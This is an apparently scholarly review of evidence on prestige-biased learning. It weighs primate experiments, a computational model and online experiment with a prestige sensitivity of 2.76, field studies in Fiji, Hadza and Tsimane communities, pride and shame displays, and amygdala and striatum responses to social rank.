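Prestige bias depends on how others treat the individual being copied, so Lee and Yamamoto go too far in concluding that prestige-biased learning occurs in other animals. A chimpanzee that copies a female because it has seen her succeed is responding to her success, and would copy her even if other chimpanzees ignored her. Researchers could test chimpanzees for prestige bias by adapting the bystander experiment that Chudek and colleagues ran with children.

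### Following old female bonobos

An old animal that knows where to find food could gain influence that it could not get by force. Tokuyama and Furuichi (2017) studied how wild bonobos at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, set off together. Lee and Yamamoto report that the oldest females tended to start these movements, whereas rank rather than age predicted which males led. They suggest that the females' knowledge of their surroundings might bring them prestige.

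Vermande and Sterck point out that leaders of primate groups do not usually need to force others to follow. But an animal may follow for reasons other than respect for the leader's knowledge. Staying with the group is safer than being alone, and primates also tend to follow relatives, close companions and dominant animals. An old female bonobo, for example, may have grown sons in the group who follow her. Vermande and Sterck note that researchers still have to find out what leaders are good at.

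Knowledge would better explain why bonobos follow an old female if they followed her most readily when food was hard to find, or stopped after she had led them to several bare trees. Their behavior would be more like prestige if they also groomed her more, or let her eat first, because she had led them to food.

### How far the evidence meets the criteria

The studies leave many gaps in the evidence on the signs and conditions listed at the start of this section. In the table, "no evidence" means that the results described here do not bear on the point.

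| Skilled animals | Others sought them out | Others groomed them more | Others copied them | Others yielded to them | Unable to coerce | Lasted beyond the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques trained on levers | Yes, some did | Yes, some did | No evidence | Partly: dominants stopped chasing them | Largely | While the levers gave no food, but more was coming |
| Vervets that opened containers | No evidence | Yes | Impossible | Briefly: dominants kept back | Largely | For an hour after the food, but more was coming |
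| Rhesus female that opened a feeder | No | Probably | Impossible | Doubtful: more submissive displays, same rank | Only towards higher-ranking monkeys | Between daily meals |
| Lemurs that opened a drawer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No evidence | Probably, for the juveniles | Yes, after the box had gone |
| Macaques that used stone tools | Not in grooming | No clear difference | Yes, by young monkeys | No, dominants stole from some | Varied | Does not apply |
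| Older, high-ranking chimpanzees | No more than the other model | No evidence | Yes | No evidence | No | No evidence |
| Old female bonobos | Others followed them | No evidence | No evidence | Others accepted their lead | Uncertain | No evidence |

No study shows the whole pattern in the same animals. Lee and Yamamoto regard more grooming and more company as key features of prestige, but they rightly warn that these do not yet amount to prestige or to a rank based on it. Most of the missing evidence concerns copying and yielding. The vervets and macaques favoured animals that fed them, and the chimpanzees copied a female who may have had power over them. Only the lemurs both paid attention to a skilled animal and stayed friendlier towards it, and nothing suggests that they gave way to it.

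The results nonetheless count against the idea that other primates value only rank. The attraction to useful companions that Chapais describes can evidently extend to low-ranking ones, and it does so within weeks when their usefulness changes. The view that animals defer to others to gain benefits of any kind explains the provider experiments particularly well, because the monkeys groomed companions who could teach them nothing.

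The experiments provide less evidence about ancestry. A monkey that learns which companion brings food has reason to stay near her, and many animals can learn such associations. Lemurs, monkeys and humans could therefore behave alike without having inherited any special feeling towards skilled individuals. The most useful evidence would come from teaching a skill to a low-ranking chimpanzee or bonobo and then recording whether others groomed it, copied it and gave way to it, but none of these studies did this.

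### A puzzle box for chimpanzees and bonobos

Lee and Yamamoto propose an experiment that would fill much of this gap. Researchers would teach a few apes to solve a new puzzle box for food, let them perform in front of companions who did not know the solution, and measure whether the performers attracted more neighbours and more grooming. If so, the researchers would then test whether other apes preferred to copy the performers and followed them when the group decided where to go. Measuring all of this in the same apes would clearly improve on having grooming results from vervets and copying results from chimpanzees.

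They also suggest varying whether the box feeds nearby animals as well as the performer, and whether animals can learn how to work it by watching. The four resulting boxes would separate three explanations of why animals favour a skilled companion.

| Box | If they want to learn | If they want any benefit | If success itself attracts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performer eats alone, others can learn | More standing | More standing | More standing |
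| Performer eats alone, others cannot learn | No change | No change | More standing |
| Everyone eats, others can learn | More standing | Most standing | More standing |
| Everyone eats, others cannot learn | No change | More standing | More standing |

The apes would need time to find out that watching one of the boxes taught them nothing, because they might at first court its performer in the hope of learning. The vervet experiment resembles the last row, and its result counts against learning as the only motive. The lemur experiment resembles the first row, where the explanations predict the same result. Combining the two experiments cannot fill in the rest of the table, because vervets and lemurs may have different motives.

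Choosing low-ranking performers would make the results easier to interpret, because fear could not explain any extra attention they received. But a stronger ape might take a low-ranking ape's food, so the box would have to deliver the reward in a way that others could not intercept. Watching the group for some weeks after the box was removed would also be useful.

Lee and Yamamoto expect chimpanzees and bonobos to differ. Male chimpanzees compete aggressively in a steep hierarchy, while bonobos are more tolerant and share food more readily. Lee and Yamamoto therefore predict that a new skill will raise a bonobo's rank more than a chimpanzee's, and that bonobos will respond more strongly to a performer who feeds others. They also predict that a skill others can learn will bring more prestige among chimpanzees, because wild chimpanzees use tools more often and in more advanced ways than wild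 bonobos, although bonobos are just as good with tools in captivity.

The prediction about learnable skills is the most relevant to information goods theory. The theory would gain support if chimpanzees gave more standing than bonobos to a performer they could learn from, but not to one who only fed them, because deference would then vary with how much each species depends on learned techniques. If both species responded more strongly to shared food, the result would instead favour Chapais and the broader view of benefits.

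## Does human prestige track knowledge well enough to be a learning adaptation?

An apprentice who follows the most admired hunter in camp will learn more than one who picks a teacher at random only if people tend to admire good hunters. Information goods theory, in which people defer to skilled individuals in return for access to them, therefore requires that prestigious people tend to have better knowledge. Prestige can sometimes lead learners to the wrong person, as long as they benefit on average from following it.

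In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly people follow prestige and asked whether natural selection would favour following it that strongly. They used a computer model of how influence spreads, an experiment with human volunteers and an evolutionary simulation. In all three, a person's prestige is the number of times others have copied them. This measure leaves out respect and admiration, but researchers can count copying exactly.

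### How a lead in followers grows

In the first model, 400 simulated individuals live at fixed points on a map and hold beliefs that make no difference to their survival. At each step, an individual occasionally invents a new belief but usually copies someone's. People gain prestige when others copy them, and this prestige fades with time. An observer is more likely to copy an individual with a higher weight, w, which depends on prestige and distance:

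w = (1 + P)^s · e^(−dD)

P is the individual's prestige. Adding 1 gives someone nobody has copied yet a small chance of being copied. The exponent s is prestige sensitivity, or how sharply observers distinguish between people with more and less prestige. If s is 0, they ignore prestige.

In the second part of the formula, D is the distance between the observer and the individual, d is how much distance matters, and e is a constant of about 2.72. This part equals 1 if the two are in the same place or d is 0, and otherwise shrinks towards zero as they get further apart. Distance can also stand for weak kinship or anything else that reduces one person's influence on another.

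Suppose Ana has a prestige score of 9, Ben has a score of 4, and both are equally far from the observer. The distance terms cancel, which leaves 10^s for Ana and 5^s for Ben. Her pull is therefore 2^s times his, which is twice his if s is 1 and about 6.8 times his if s is 2.76. Now suppose d is 1.5 and Ana is one unit further away than Ben, which cuts her relative pull to 22% of what it was. She then has less than half of Ben's pull if s is 1, but about 1.5 times his if s is 2.76.

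Ana's lead over time also depends on whether s is above or below 1. If observers could choose only between Ana and Ben and s were 1, two-thirds would choose Ana, roughly preserving her two-to-one lead. With s at 2.76, 87% would choose her, so her lead would grow with every round. With s below 1, Ben would tend to catch up.

The full model behaved in much the same way. Influence was fairly even when sensitivity was low, but when distance mattered little, influence became very unequal once sensitivity passed about 1.25. When distance did not matter at all and sensitivity was 1.5 or more, the whole population ended up following one individual.

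Everyone in this model was equally skilled, so the leader rose through luck or location. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, had already found that when simulated people choose whom to copy by counting past copiers, a few individuals get most of the followers even though none has better information. A large following is therefore not evidence of knowledge. To test whether prestige tracks skill, Morgan and colleagues needed people who differed in skill.

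### Judging dots

Researchers recruited 800 people online and assigned them to 80 groups of 10, though only 501 finished every trial. In each trial, participants saw 80 dots for one second, 42 of one colour and 38 of the other, and judged whether blue or yellow was more common. They were right about 65% of the time.

After ten trials alone, participants did 40 more in which they gave their own answer and then had to choose a group member to copy. A table showed how often others had copied each member. It also showed how accurate each member's own first answers had been over the last one, three, five or ten trials, depending on the group. Participants earned money for correct answers, including copied ones.

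The researchers estimated prestige sensitivity at 2.76, with a likely range of 2.61 to 2.91. Their formula used P instead of the first model's 1 + P, left out distance, and added separate contributions from accuracy and random choice. Under this formula, Ana's pull from prestige would be about 9.4 times Ben's, but accuracy and chance would also affect whom people copied.

Influence within the groups was very unequal. The Gini coefficient for prestige, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), averaged 0.47. A coefficient of that size would be high for incomes in a modern country.

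| Accuracy information in the table | Weight on prestige relative to accuracy | Gini coefficient of prestige | Link between skill and prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last trial | 3.35 | 0.51 | Weak and uncertain |
| Last 3 trials | 0.70 | 0.39 | Clearly positive |
| Last 5 trials | 0.41 | 0.49 | Clearly positive |
| Last 10 trials | 0.40 | 0.51 | Clearly positive, and much stronger than with one trial |

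Participants relied mainly on prestige when they could see only one trial, and shifted towards accuracy as they saw more. This is sensible, because one trial is weak evidence of skill. Suppose one person is right 75% of the time and another 55%. In a single trial, the better one will outscore the other only about 34% of the time, and they will tie more than half the time. Over ten trials, the better one will have the higher score about 77% of the time.

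Prestige was also a poor guide to skill in the groups that relied on it most. When people could see only the last trial, a member who was one standard deviation more accurate than the group average had about 8% more prestige, and the true difference could have been zero. When they could see ten trials, such a member had about 51% more. Yet influence was equally concentrated in both cases.

Prestige can combine many people's judgements into a more reliable one, but only if those people have some evidence to judge by. Otherwise, relying on how often someone has been copied mostly magnifies early luck, which Robin Watson, one of the researchers, described to ASU News as a "snowball effect". The theory therefore works best when skill is hard but not impossible to judge, because learners hardly need prestige when skill is easy to see, and prestige can't help them much when nobody can judge it.

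The experiment tested only part of information goods theory. Copying required no gifts, help or patience, so the experiment could not show whether people will give something up for access to an expert. Participants also got an answer without learning to judge dots better, which made them more like the canoe-builder's customers than his apprentices. The view that people defer for benefits of any kind would predict the same choices.

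The participants also had no choice about copying. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that did give people a choice. In groups, 269 people took an online quiz in which they could answer each question themselves or press a button marked "Ask Someone Else". In the second round, those who pressed it could choose what information to see about the other players.

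People preferred seeing how often others had copied each player to seeing a random player number, if the earlier copiers had known the players' scores. When the scores were available, they preferred to see those. But even in the groups with useful information, people copied on only about 14% of questions in the second round, and those groups did not reliably outscore the groups without it. The three best players were all in groups that never saw scores, and others copied them only two, three and five times. So people can use prestige sensibly without gaining much from it, and good players can go unnoticed.

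### What selection favoured in a simulation

Morgan and colleagues then simulated 2,000 individuals for 5,000 generations to see how much prestige sensitivity would evolve. In each generation, the individuals split into groups of 20 and chose whom to defer to in each of 40 trials. Most had between a 20% and an 80% chance of solving the task, and they did not inherit this ability from their parents. They saw how often others had deferred to each group member and how that member had done on one, three, five or ten attempts.

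Each individual's choices depended on three inherited numbers: sensitivity to prestige, sensitivity to accuracy, and the weight of prestige relative to accuracy. Individuals who deferred to more able companions had more offspring. The offspring inherited a blend of their parents' numbers, with small mutations.

In the simulation, prestige sensitivity settled near 3, close to the 2.76 measured in people. Accuracy sensitivity settled near 20, compared with about 22 in the experiment. At a sensitivity of 22, people respond strongly to small differences in accuracy, so a member with eight correct answers out of ten gets about 20 times as much accuracy-based influence as one with seven. The simulation also suggested that both sensitivities should rise modestly as information improves. The researchers had not expected this, but they found the same pattern when they reanalysed the experiment.

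The simulation failed to predict how people weighed prestige against accuracy. Simulated individuals always gave prestige more weight, whereas people did so only when they could see a single trial. Across the four levels of information, the simulated and human weightings tended to move in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.89), though four points are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

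Morgan and colleagues suggest that people trust prestige less because things other than skill can distort it in real life. Nothing could distort it in the simulation, where every individual began each generation with the same score and gained prestige only when others deferred to them. The explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it. They could let simulated individuals gain followers through looks or family connections, then check whether selection reduced the weight on prestige without changing the sensitivities.

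The simulation does answer one objection to information goods theory, that following the crowd might be too unreliable for selection to favour it. Following the crowd can be beneficial even when each individual has only a rough idea of who is skilled. But the simulated followers gave nothing to the people they followed, so the result supports prestige bias much more directly than it supports the idea that followers give something in return for access.

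### Fishers, yam growers and healers

Villagers know one another far better than strangers in an online experiment do. Henrich and Broesch (2011), in *On the nature of cultural transmission networks*, interviewed people on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where families live mainly by fishing and growing yams and cassava. In 2006, they asked villagers who the best fishers and yam growers were and who knew most about medicinal plants. Two years later, they asked villagers whom they would go to for advice on each subject. They could compare the two sets of answers in two neighbouring villages.

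| Subject of advice | Reputation | Increase in the odds that someone would ask for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | Among the best spear fishers | 9.9 times |
| Fishing | Among the best yam growers | 2.2 times |
| Yams | Among the best yam growers | 7.3 times |
| Yams | Among the best spear fishers | 2.4 times |
| Medicinal plants | Among the most knowledgeable about them | 25 times |
| Medicinal plants | Among the best yam growers | 2.5 times |

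In the Fijian study, people mainly wanted advice from those with a good reputation in the subject itself. The researchers weighed more than 1,700 fish over six years and found a correlation of 0.84 between the villagers' ranking of fishers and the fishers' efficiency. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* interprets the study as evidence that people copy those who seem successful, whether or not they are, though in fishing, at least, those who seemed successful mostly were.

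Henrich and Broesch had no such measurements for yams or medicine. Reputation was the strongest predictor for medicinal plants, where it is hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. A healer's reputation could therefore rest on real knowledge or on years of people following one another, much like prestige in the dot groups that saw only one trial.

Reputation also carried over from one subject to another, as Henrich and Gil-White predicted, but not to every subject. Good fishers were not asked more questions about medicine. People with more schooling were asked fewer questions on all three subjects, although education is generally prestigious on the island. If learners copied anyone prestigious, these people should have been asked more. The villagers seem to have considered what each person was likely to know, since time spent in school leaves less time for learning to fish and garden.

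The carry-over between fishing and yams could reflect prestige bias, but the villagers might also have reasoned that a careful, hard-working fisher probably grows good yams. Jiménez and Mesoudi also consider success in another domain a problematic measure of prestige, because Henrich and Gil-White described prestige as domain-specific. The interviews recorded whom people said they would ask, so they do not show whether anyone learned from the answer.

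Among the studies that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, the best test of whether reputation tracks skill comes from the Hadza of Tanzania, because the researchers measured the skills directly. Hadza hunters with better reputations shot more accurately, could pull a stronger bow and recognised more animal calls, though they did not have sharper eyesight.

Respect and influence do not always go together. Among the Tsimane, good hunters received more respect but had no more say in community disputes than other men. Schooling and fluent Spanish did predict influence. Jiménez and Mesoudi repeat a suggestion that people may go on respecting a skill after it has lost much of its practical value. A young man who copied the most respected elder might then learn to hunt very well when clerical skills would be more useful to his village.

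The Tsimane study in which villagers named important men found no link between knowledge of medicinal plants and being named for personal qualities. This is weak evidence against the theory, because only 2.5% of nominations were for being knowledgeable. The researchers also counted the most common answer about each plant as correct, so an expert who knew something unusual would have lost marks.

### Respected members who were no better at the quiz

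In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, Brand and Mesoudi (2019) tested the link between prestige and knowledge among people who already knew one another. They recruited 30 groups of five from chess clubs, sports teams, bands, businesses and other organisations in Cornwall, England. Each person took a 40-question general knowledge quiz alone, then the group took it together. Members voted privately for someone to represent them in a bonus round with a £500 prize, and rated one another's prestige.

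People with more prestige did not score higher on the quiz or get more votes. Votes tended to go to people who had scored well individually, although nobody had seen the scores. Members had apparently noticed during the group discussion who knew the answers, and they chose that person over the one they most respected. They had money at stake and could judge skill directly, and the theory predicts that prestige matters least under those conditions.

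The lack of a link between quiz scores and prestige is a bigger problem for the theory. Brand and Mesoudi suggest that prestige may be specific to a group's usual activity, or may change too slowly for one quiz to affect it. Both ideas are reasonable. A chess club has little reason to honour someone for doing well on an unrelated quiz, and testing the members on chess would have been fairer to the theory. But if prestige indicates knowledge only in the field where a person earned it, learners have less reason to follow prestigious people in other fields.

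One result fits the theory well. Before the quiz, members named people in their group they would like to learn from, and those people later received higher ratings for prestige but not for dominance. Team captains and administrators received higher ratings for both. However, likeable people also had much more prestige, and we often want to learn from people we like.

### Whether prestige bias explains anything extra

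Many of these choices look like ordinary good sense, and in *Rethinking prestige bias* (2020) the philosopher Azita Chellappoo asks what a special bias explains that people's goals and reasoning do not. She imagines a pregnant woman in Cambridge who consults her mother, her doctor and the National Health Service website about which foods to avoid. An evolved bias is not needed to explain why she listens to them. In Fiji, pregnant women learn which fish to avoid from relatives and respected "wise women", which researchers have cited as an example of prestige-biased learning. Chellappoo argues that the Fijian women could be consulting experts for the same reasons as the woman in Cambridge.

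In her view, prestige bias would explain something extra if it were automatic and hard to override. People would then copy prestigious individuals even when prestige was a bad guide, often without realizing it. She considers the evidence for this mixed. In one experiment, five-year-olds copied more pointless actions from their head teacher than from less important adults, but the children also knew the head teacher and were used to obeying her. A later experiment with strangers found no such effect. Users of the website Reddit rated social influence as a minor reason for their votes, but there is better evidence of unnoticed influence from a separate experiment on online voting, in which adding fake positive votes led people to add real ones.

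An experiment by Atkisson and colleagues (2012) also suggests that people can rely on prestige too much. Participants designed virtual arrowheads and could see made-up figures for how long others had looked at each design. They used these viewing times as much as the designs' actual scores. But nobody had told them the times were made up, and following what seems to interest other people is not irrational.

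Her critique is persuasive about individual studies but goes too far if it implies that flexible behaviour cannot be an adaptation. Hunger is an adaptation, and a hungry person can wait for dinner or refuse food that smells bad. People might likewise have an evolved interest in whomever others copy and set it aside when they have better information. Reasoning and evolved motives can also work together. A woman might decide that the best arrowhead maker is worth watching and also admire her without deciding to.

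Chellappoo also objects that laboratory studies often call someone prestigious just because others are watching or copying them, whereas many people admired the physicist Stephen Hawking without wanting to copy him. She compares this approach to defining depression as low serotonin and then using that definition to test whether serotonin is linked to depression.

The dot experiment uses a definition of this kind, but its results were not true by definition, because participants could have ignored the copy counts and the counts could have been unrelated to skill. The objection does limit how the figure of 2.76 can be interpreted. The figure measures how strongly people prefer to copy those whom many others have copied, which may be closer to following a majority than to admiring anyone.

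### What a match between model and behaviour can establish

Morgan and colleagues argue that the close match between the simulated and measured sensitivities suggests that prestige psychology is an evolved adaptation. The match is good evidence that following prestige this strongly is useful in tasks of this kind, but much weaker evidence about where the tendency comes from.

In a simulation where careless pedestrians die young, pedestrians would evolve a habit of looking both ways before crossing a road. People do this too, but they learn it as children. Natural selection and learning often produce the same behaviour because both favour what works.

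The same could be true of prestige. Before the experiment, the adult volunteers had spent years finding out whether popular teachers, restaurants and products were any good. If following popular choices had usually served them well, they could have learned to do so about as strongly as the simulated individuals evolved to. Even a close numerical match would not show whether the tendency was learned or evolved, because good learning and natural selection would both bring it close to the strength that gives the best results.

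People might also learn the rule from one another. Chellappoo discusses the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's proposal that many rules about whom to copy are products of culture. An apprentice might hear that he should copy the boat-builder with the largest fleet, try it, and later pass the advice on.

The simulation could not show that the sensitivities have a genetic basis, because the researchers assumed one. They made the sensitivities heritable and tested which values would spread. The same calculations could have produced the same result if offspring had learned those values from their parents. The disagreement over accuracy doesn't establish a genetic basis either. People may have learned from experience that popularity can mislead, or selection may have made them wary of it over many generations.

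The simulation also contains nothing peculiar to humans. Its individuals do not need language, teaching or cumulative culture. They only need to differ in ability, see whom others follow and benefit from following able companions, so any animal that met these conditions might evolve some sensitivity to prestige. Morgan and colleagues call prestige uniquely human, but they assumed this and did not test it.

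A simulated individual's sensitivity is a number, with no emotion or brain circuit behind it. Selection could have pushed that number towards 3 either by producing a new motive or by making an old attraction to useful companions respond to the sight of other followers.

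## Which emotions, displays and brain responses are shared with other primates?

Two species can both follow successful companions but feel quite differently about them, so researchers compare emotions and brain activity across species to find out whether humans inherited the motives behind prestige. Because other primates can't describe their feelings, researchers have to infer their emotions mainly from posture and behaviour.

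### Pride and the postures of powerful apes

*The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* (Tracy and Witkower, 2026) describes the complete pride expression as an upright, expanded posture with a small smile, the head tilted up about 20 degrees, and the arms raised or the hands on the hips. At the 2004 Olympics, judo athletes from 36 nations lifted their heads, pushed out their chests and raised their arms far more often after winning than after losing. Winners at the Paralympics made several of the same movements, including some athletes who were blind from birth and had never seen anyone look proud.

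People therefore probably do not need to learn the pride expression, though they do learn when to hide it. Chinese athletes showed less pride than American athletes after beating someone from their own country, but about as much after beating a foreigner. On a remote Fijian island where custom discourages any show of status, villagers still automatically linked the posture with high rank.

A trait can be innate in humans without being older than humans. Tracy and Witkower report a proposal that the expression descends from other primates' dominance displays. Chimpanzees raise their arms and expand their bodies before a fight and after defeating a rival, gorillas beat their chests, and dominant Old World monkeys strut. Inheritance is plausible because these species are close relatives of ours, but birds, reptiles, fish and arachnids also expand their bodies to signal high rank. Looking big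 is useful to any animal that may have to fight, so the habit has probably evolved many times. A detail that chimpanzees and humans share but that doesn't make them look bigger would be better evidence of homology.

The proposal also does not explain why people don't read the human expression as a threat. Tracy and Witkower describe experiments that varied head tilt, posture and smiling separately. A raised head, an expanded posture and a slight smile together gave the strongest impression of prestige and no impression of dominance. People looked dominant with an expanded posture, a lowered head and a neutral face. The Mayangna, who live in a remote part of Nicaragua, made the same distinction. They judged that proud-looking people would lead because others admired and learned from them, not because they intimidated people.

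Human displays of prestige and dominance both share an expanded posture with ape displays, while the smile and the tilt of the head distinguish prestige from dominance. We would expect this if humans co-opted an old threat display and added signs that it was harmless. Some primatologists think the human smile descends from a silent grin like the one macaques use to acknowledge a superior. If so, the prestige display combines a signal of high rank, the expanded posture, with a signal of low rank, the smile.

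The pride expression also affects whom people copy. In one set of experiments, participants could earn money for answering hard trivia questions correctly. They copied a group member more often when he displayed pride than when he looked neutral, happy or ashamed. This fits the idea that pride attracts learners, but the participants may simply have reasoned that someone who looks proud probably knows the answer.

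Evidence that pride prepares the body for a fight is much weaker. An early experiment found that holding an expansive pose raised testosterone, but most later attempts failed to reproduce this. People who pose this way do reliably report feeling more powerful.

### Two kinds of pride

Psychologists distinguish authentic pride, a feeling of accomplishment and confidence, from hubristic pride, which is arrogant and conceited. *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status* (Cheng, Tracy and Henrich, 2010) proposes that authentic pride evolved to help people gain prestige, and hubristic pride to help them gain dominance. Someone who is proud of a well-made canoe has a reason to build another and may be pleasant enough to attract apprentices, while someone who feels superior to other people may find it easier to threaten them.

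In one study, 191 undergraduates described their own pride, personality and ways of gaining rank. In the other, university athletes reported how prone they were to each kind of pride, and their teammates rated them for dominance and prestige. Both studies linked hubristic pride with dominance and authentic pride with prestige. The teammates' ratings are better evidence than self-reports, because a conceited athlete may overestimate his own influence.

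These results do not show whether pride leads to rank or the reverse, and Cheng and colleagues thought both could happen. They also suggested, as an exception, that an expert surrounded by admirers might benefit from some arrogance, because it could increase the deference that learners have to show.

Neither study compared humans with other animals. Nobody has shown that chimpanzees feel conceited after a victory, so we cannot conclude that hubristic pride is the older feeling just because dominance is older than prestige. Posture would not settle the question either, because even in humans, observers cannot distinguish the two kinds of pride by expression alone.

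### Shame without a stronger opponent

An ashamed person slumps, lowers their head, looks away and says little. Landers and Sznycer (2022), in *The evolution of shame and its display*, list similar signs of submission in macaques, chimpanzees, lemurs, dogs, lizards, fish and crabs. They leave open how many of these are homologous with human shame. The range of species is again a reason for caution, since looking smaller is an obvious way for any animal to appear harmless.

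The causes of shame differ more between species than the posture does. A macaque submits to an animal that could hurt it, whereas people can be ashamed in front of someone much weaker. Landers and Sznycer argue that shame evolved to limit the harm people suffer when others value them less. They cite studies in the United States, India and Israel in which some participants rated how ashamed they would be of acts such as theft or bad table manners, and others rated how badly they would think of someone who did them. The acts participants would be most ashamed of were also those others condemned most, and the same was true in 15 small-scale societies.

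*Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?* extends this reasoning to pride, which it treats as a way of getting others to value us more. On this view, pride and shame both respond to how much other people value us. That would suit a species whose members need one another's help and give rank to those who provide it.

The posture could still be older than its present use. A person who breaks a promise might avoid punishment by adopting the posture that an ancestor used to give in to a stronger rival. Landers and Sznycer also suggest that slumping and keeping quiet could make an ashamed person harder to notice or identify, but nobody had tested this idea when they wrote.

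### Whether monkeys admire anyone

Pride and shame are mainly the feelings of people who have gained or lost standing. The origin of prestige depends more on admiration, the feeling of those who grant prestige. Cheng and colleagues wrote that humans copy and defer to some superiors but fear and avoid others, and that only one of these responses has a parallel in other primates.

That claim was too strong. Monkeys often groom higher-ranking companions, and lemurs became friendlier towards group members that had learned to open a box. But researchers have recorded whom these animals approach, not what they feel. Admiration also has no posture as well documented as those of pride and shame. People bow to tyrants as well as to teachers, so a monkey's bow would not be enough to show that it felt admiration.

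Gervais and Fessler's account of respect as a lasting attitude suggests some better signs. A monkey that respects a companion should be upset when she is hurt and slow to turn on her. It should also keep seeking her company for a while after she falls in rank and has less to offer. A monkey that had only feared her should lose interest or take the chance to attack. This loyalty might still be ordinary friendship, so researchers would also have to show that it depended on how capable the companion had been.

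### Paying to look at a powerful face

*Monkeys Pay Per View* (Deaner, Khera and Platt, 2005) measured how much juice male rhesus macaques would give up to see pictures of particular companions. A thirsty monkey chose between two squares on a screen by looking at one of them. Both gave juice, but one also showed a picture for less than a second. The researchers varied the amounts of juice to find when the monkey chose the two squares equally often. For example, if it chose equally often between ten drops without a picture and nine drops with one, the picture was worth one drop to it.

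Four male monkeys took part, two in the first experiment and three in the second, with one in both. They gave up juice to see the faces of high-ranking monkeys and the hindquarters of females, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking faces. The difference in value between high-ranking and low-ranking faces was about 10% of the average amount of juice on offer. Brightness, contrast, size and redness did not explain the preference.

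The monkeys were trading for information. People also buy information about things they dislike, as when a shopkeeper installs a camera to watch for thieves. Members of the same team later suggested that male monkeys value seeing dominant faces because these predict threat, and female hindquarters because these predict reward. *Neural systems that facilitate the representation of social rank* (Dwortz, Curley and colleagues, 2022) lists three reasons why subordinates in many species watch their superiors: to avoid aggression, to notice chances to rise, and to learn from successful animals. Only learning resembles the motive in Henrich and Gil-White's theory.

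Once a face appeared, the monkeys looked at high-ranking and low-ranking ones for about the same time, but this does not settle whether high-ranking faces attracted them. A direct stare is a threat among rhesus macaques, so a monkey may look away even from a face it likes. When the researchers brought males from different cages face to face, the low-ranking ones looked at their opponents only 5% of the time, compared with 30% for the high-ranking ones.

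Two of the four males were high-ranking, and they valued high-ranking faces too. Subordinates' fear of their superiors therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although a high-ranking male has good reason to watch his rivals.

Individual monkeys may also differ. *Serotonin Transporter Genotype Modulates Social Reward and Punishment in Rhesus Macaques* describes a similar test of four males. Two had one combination of variants of a gene that affects the brain chemical serotonin, and two had another. The value they placed on different kinds of picture differed between the two pairs, but with so few animals, other differences between them could easily have produced this result.

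A researcher could separate vigilance from attraction by showing a monkey the faces of two equally high-ranking companions, one that often defends it and one that often attacks it. A researcher could also photograph a low-ranking monkey before and after she learns to open a feeder for the group. If her companions began to give up juice to see her picture, they would be responding to her usefulness, since they would have no new reason to fear her.

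### Rank and juice in the amygdala

The amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, helps animals learn what is dangerous and what is rewarding. Dwortz and colleagues describe evidence that cells in the macaque amygdala fire at different rates in response to the faces of familiar monkeys of different ranks. In a 2018 experiment, researchers recorded these cells in two male rhesus macaques that had lived in the same group of ten males for more than five years.

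The two monkeys saw the faces of eight companions and, in separate blocks of trials, three abstract images. They had learned that one abstract image led to two drops of liquid, another to one drop and the third to none. Every face led to one drop, so a high-ranking monkey's face did not predict a larger drink. The researchers also recorded activity in the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortices, two frontal brain regions involved in judging rewards.

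| Brain region | Cells recorded | Cells whose firing varied with the rank of the face | Cells whose firing varied with the expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | 196 | 30.6% | 38.9% |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 134 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 187 | 6.3% | 39.2% |

The researchers then trained a computer program to identify, from the firing of amygdala cells, whether a monkey was looking at the two-drop image or the no-drop image. Without any training on faces, the program also distinguished the highest-ranking monkey's face from the lowest-ranking monkey's more often than chance. It grouped the highest-ranking monkey's face with the image that signaled the most juice. The same method failed in the other two regions.

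This match held only from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared. Over the next 0.3 seconds, the program instead matched the lowest-ranking face with the large reward. Different groups of cells seem to have been responsible at different times. The finding is strong evidence that the amygdala uses some of the same cells for rank and reward, but it does not show that monkeys find a high-ranking companion's face pleasant.

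It also gives little evidence about why rank matters to them. Human observers had ranked the monkeys by their aggressive and submissive behaviour. A cell that fires more for the top male could be tracking who wins fights, who might attack or who controls access to food. None of the eight faces belonged to a low-ranking animal valued for a skill, so the study lacked the comparison that would bear on prestige.

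### Regions that handle many kinds of value

A brain region that responds to both rank and juice may be estimating how much things matter in general, rather than rank specifically. *Multidimensional neural selectivity in the primate amygdala* (2019) reports that amygdala cells that appear to specialise in faces or eyes are likely to respond to other things too when a task makes those things relevant. *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* reports that some amygdala cells also learn an object's value by observation, signalling how rewarding it is in the same way whether the monkey has tried it or has watched a partner choose it. Macaques therefore have brain cells that can use information from companions, although they lack human culture.

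Other regions encode rank and reward more separately. In the macaque ventral striatum, a region important for reward and motivation, few of the cells that distinguish dominant from subordinate faces also respond to a liquid reward, according to *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*. *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications* describes orbitofrontal cells that signalled either the amount of juice or the value of a picture of another monkey, but not both. So the brain's reward system does not process rank uniformly, even within a single species.

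Some of this machinery is much older than primates. Dwortz and colleagues describe lizards with damage to the ventral striatum on one side of the brain. The lizards missed an intruder's dominance signals on the side of their vision served by the damaged half, but noticed them on the other side. If the ventral striatum helps lizards, macaques and humans to recognise rank, their common ancestor may have used it for this too. However, a lizard's need to recognise a dangerous intruder is very different from an apprentice's admiration for a canoe-builder.

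### Human brain responses to rank

Caroline Zink and her colleagues at the US National Institute of Mental Health scanned the brains of 72 people playing a computer game for money. The participants believed that the researchers had ranked them by skill against other players, whose pictures and scores they saw from time to time. In fact, a computer simulated the other players and the researchers had fixed the results. The ventral striatum responded as strongly to a possible change in rank as to winning money, according to the institute's *Human Brain Appears “Hard-Wired” for Hierarchy* (2008).

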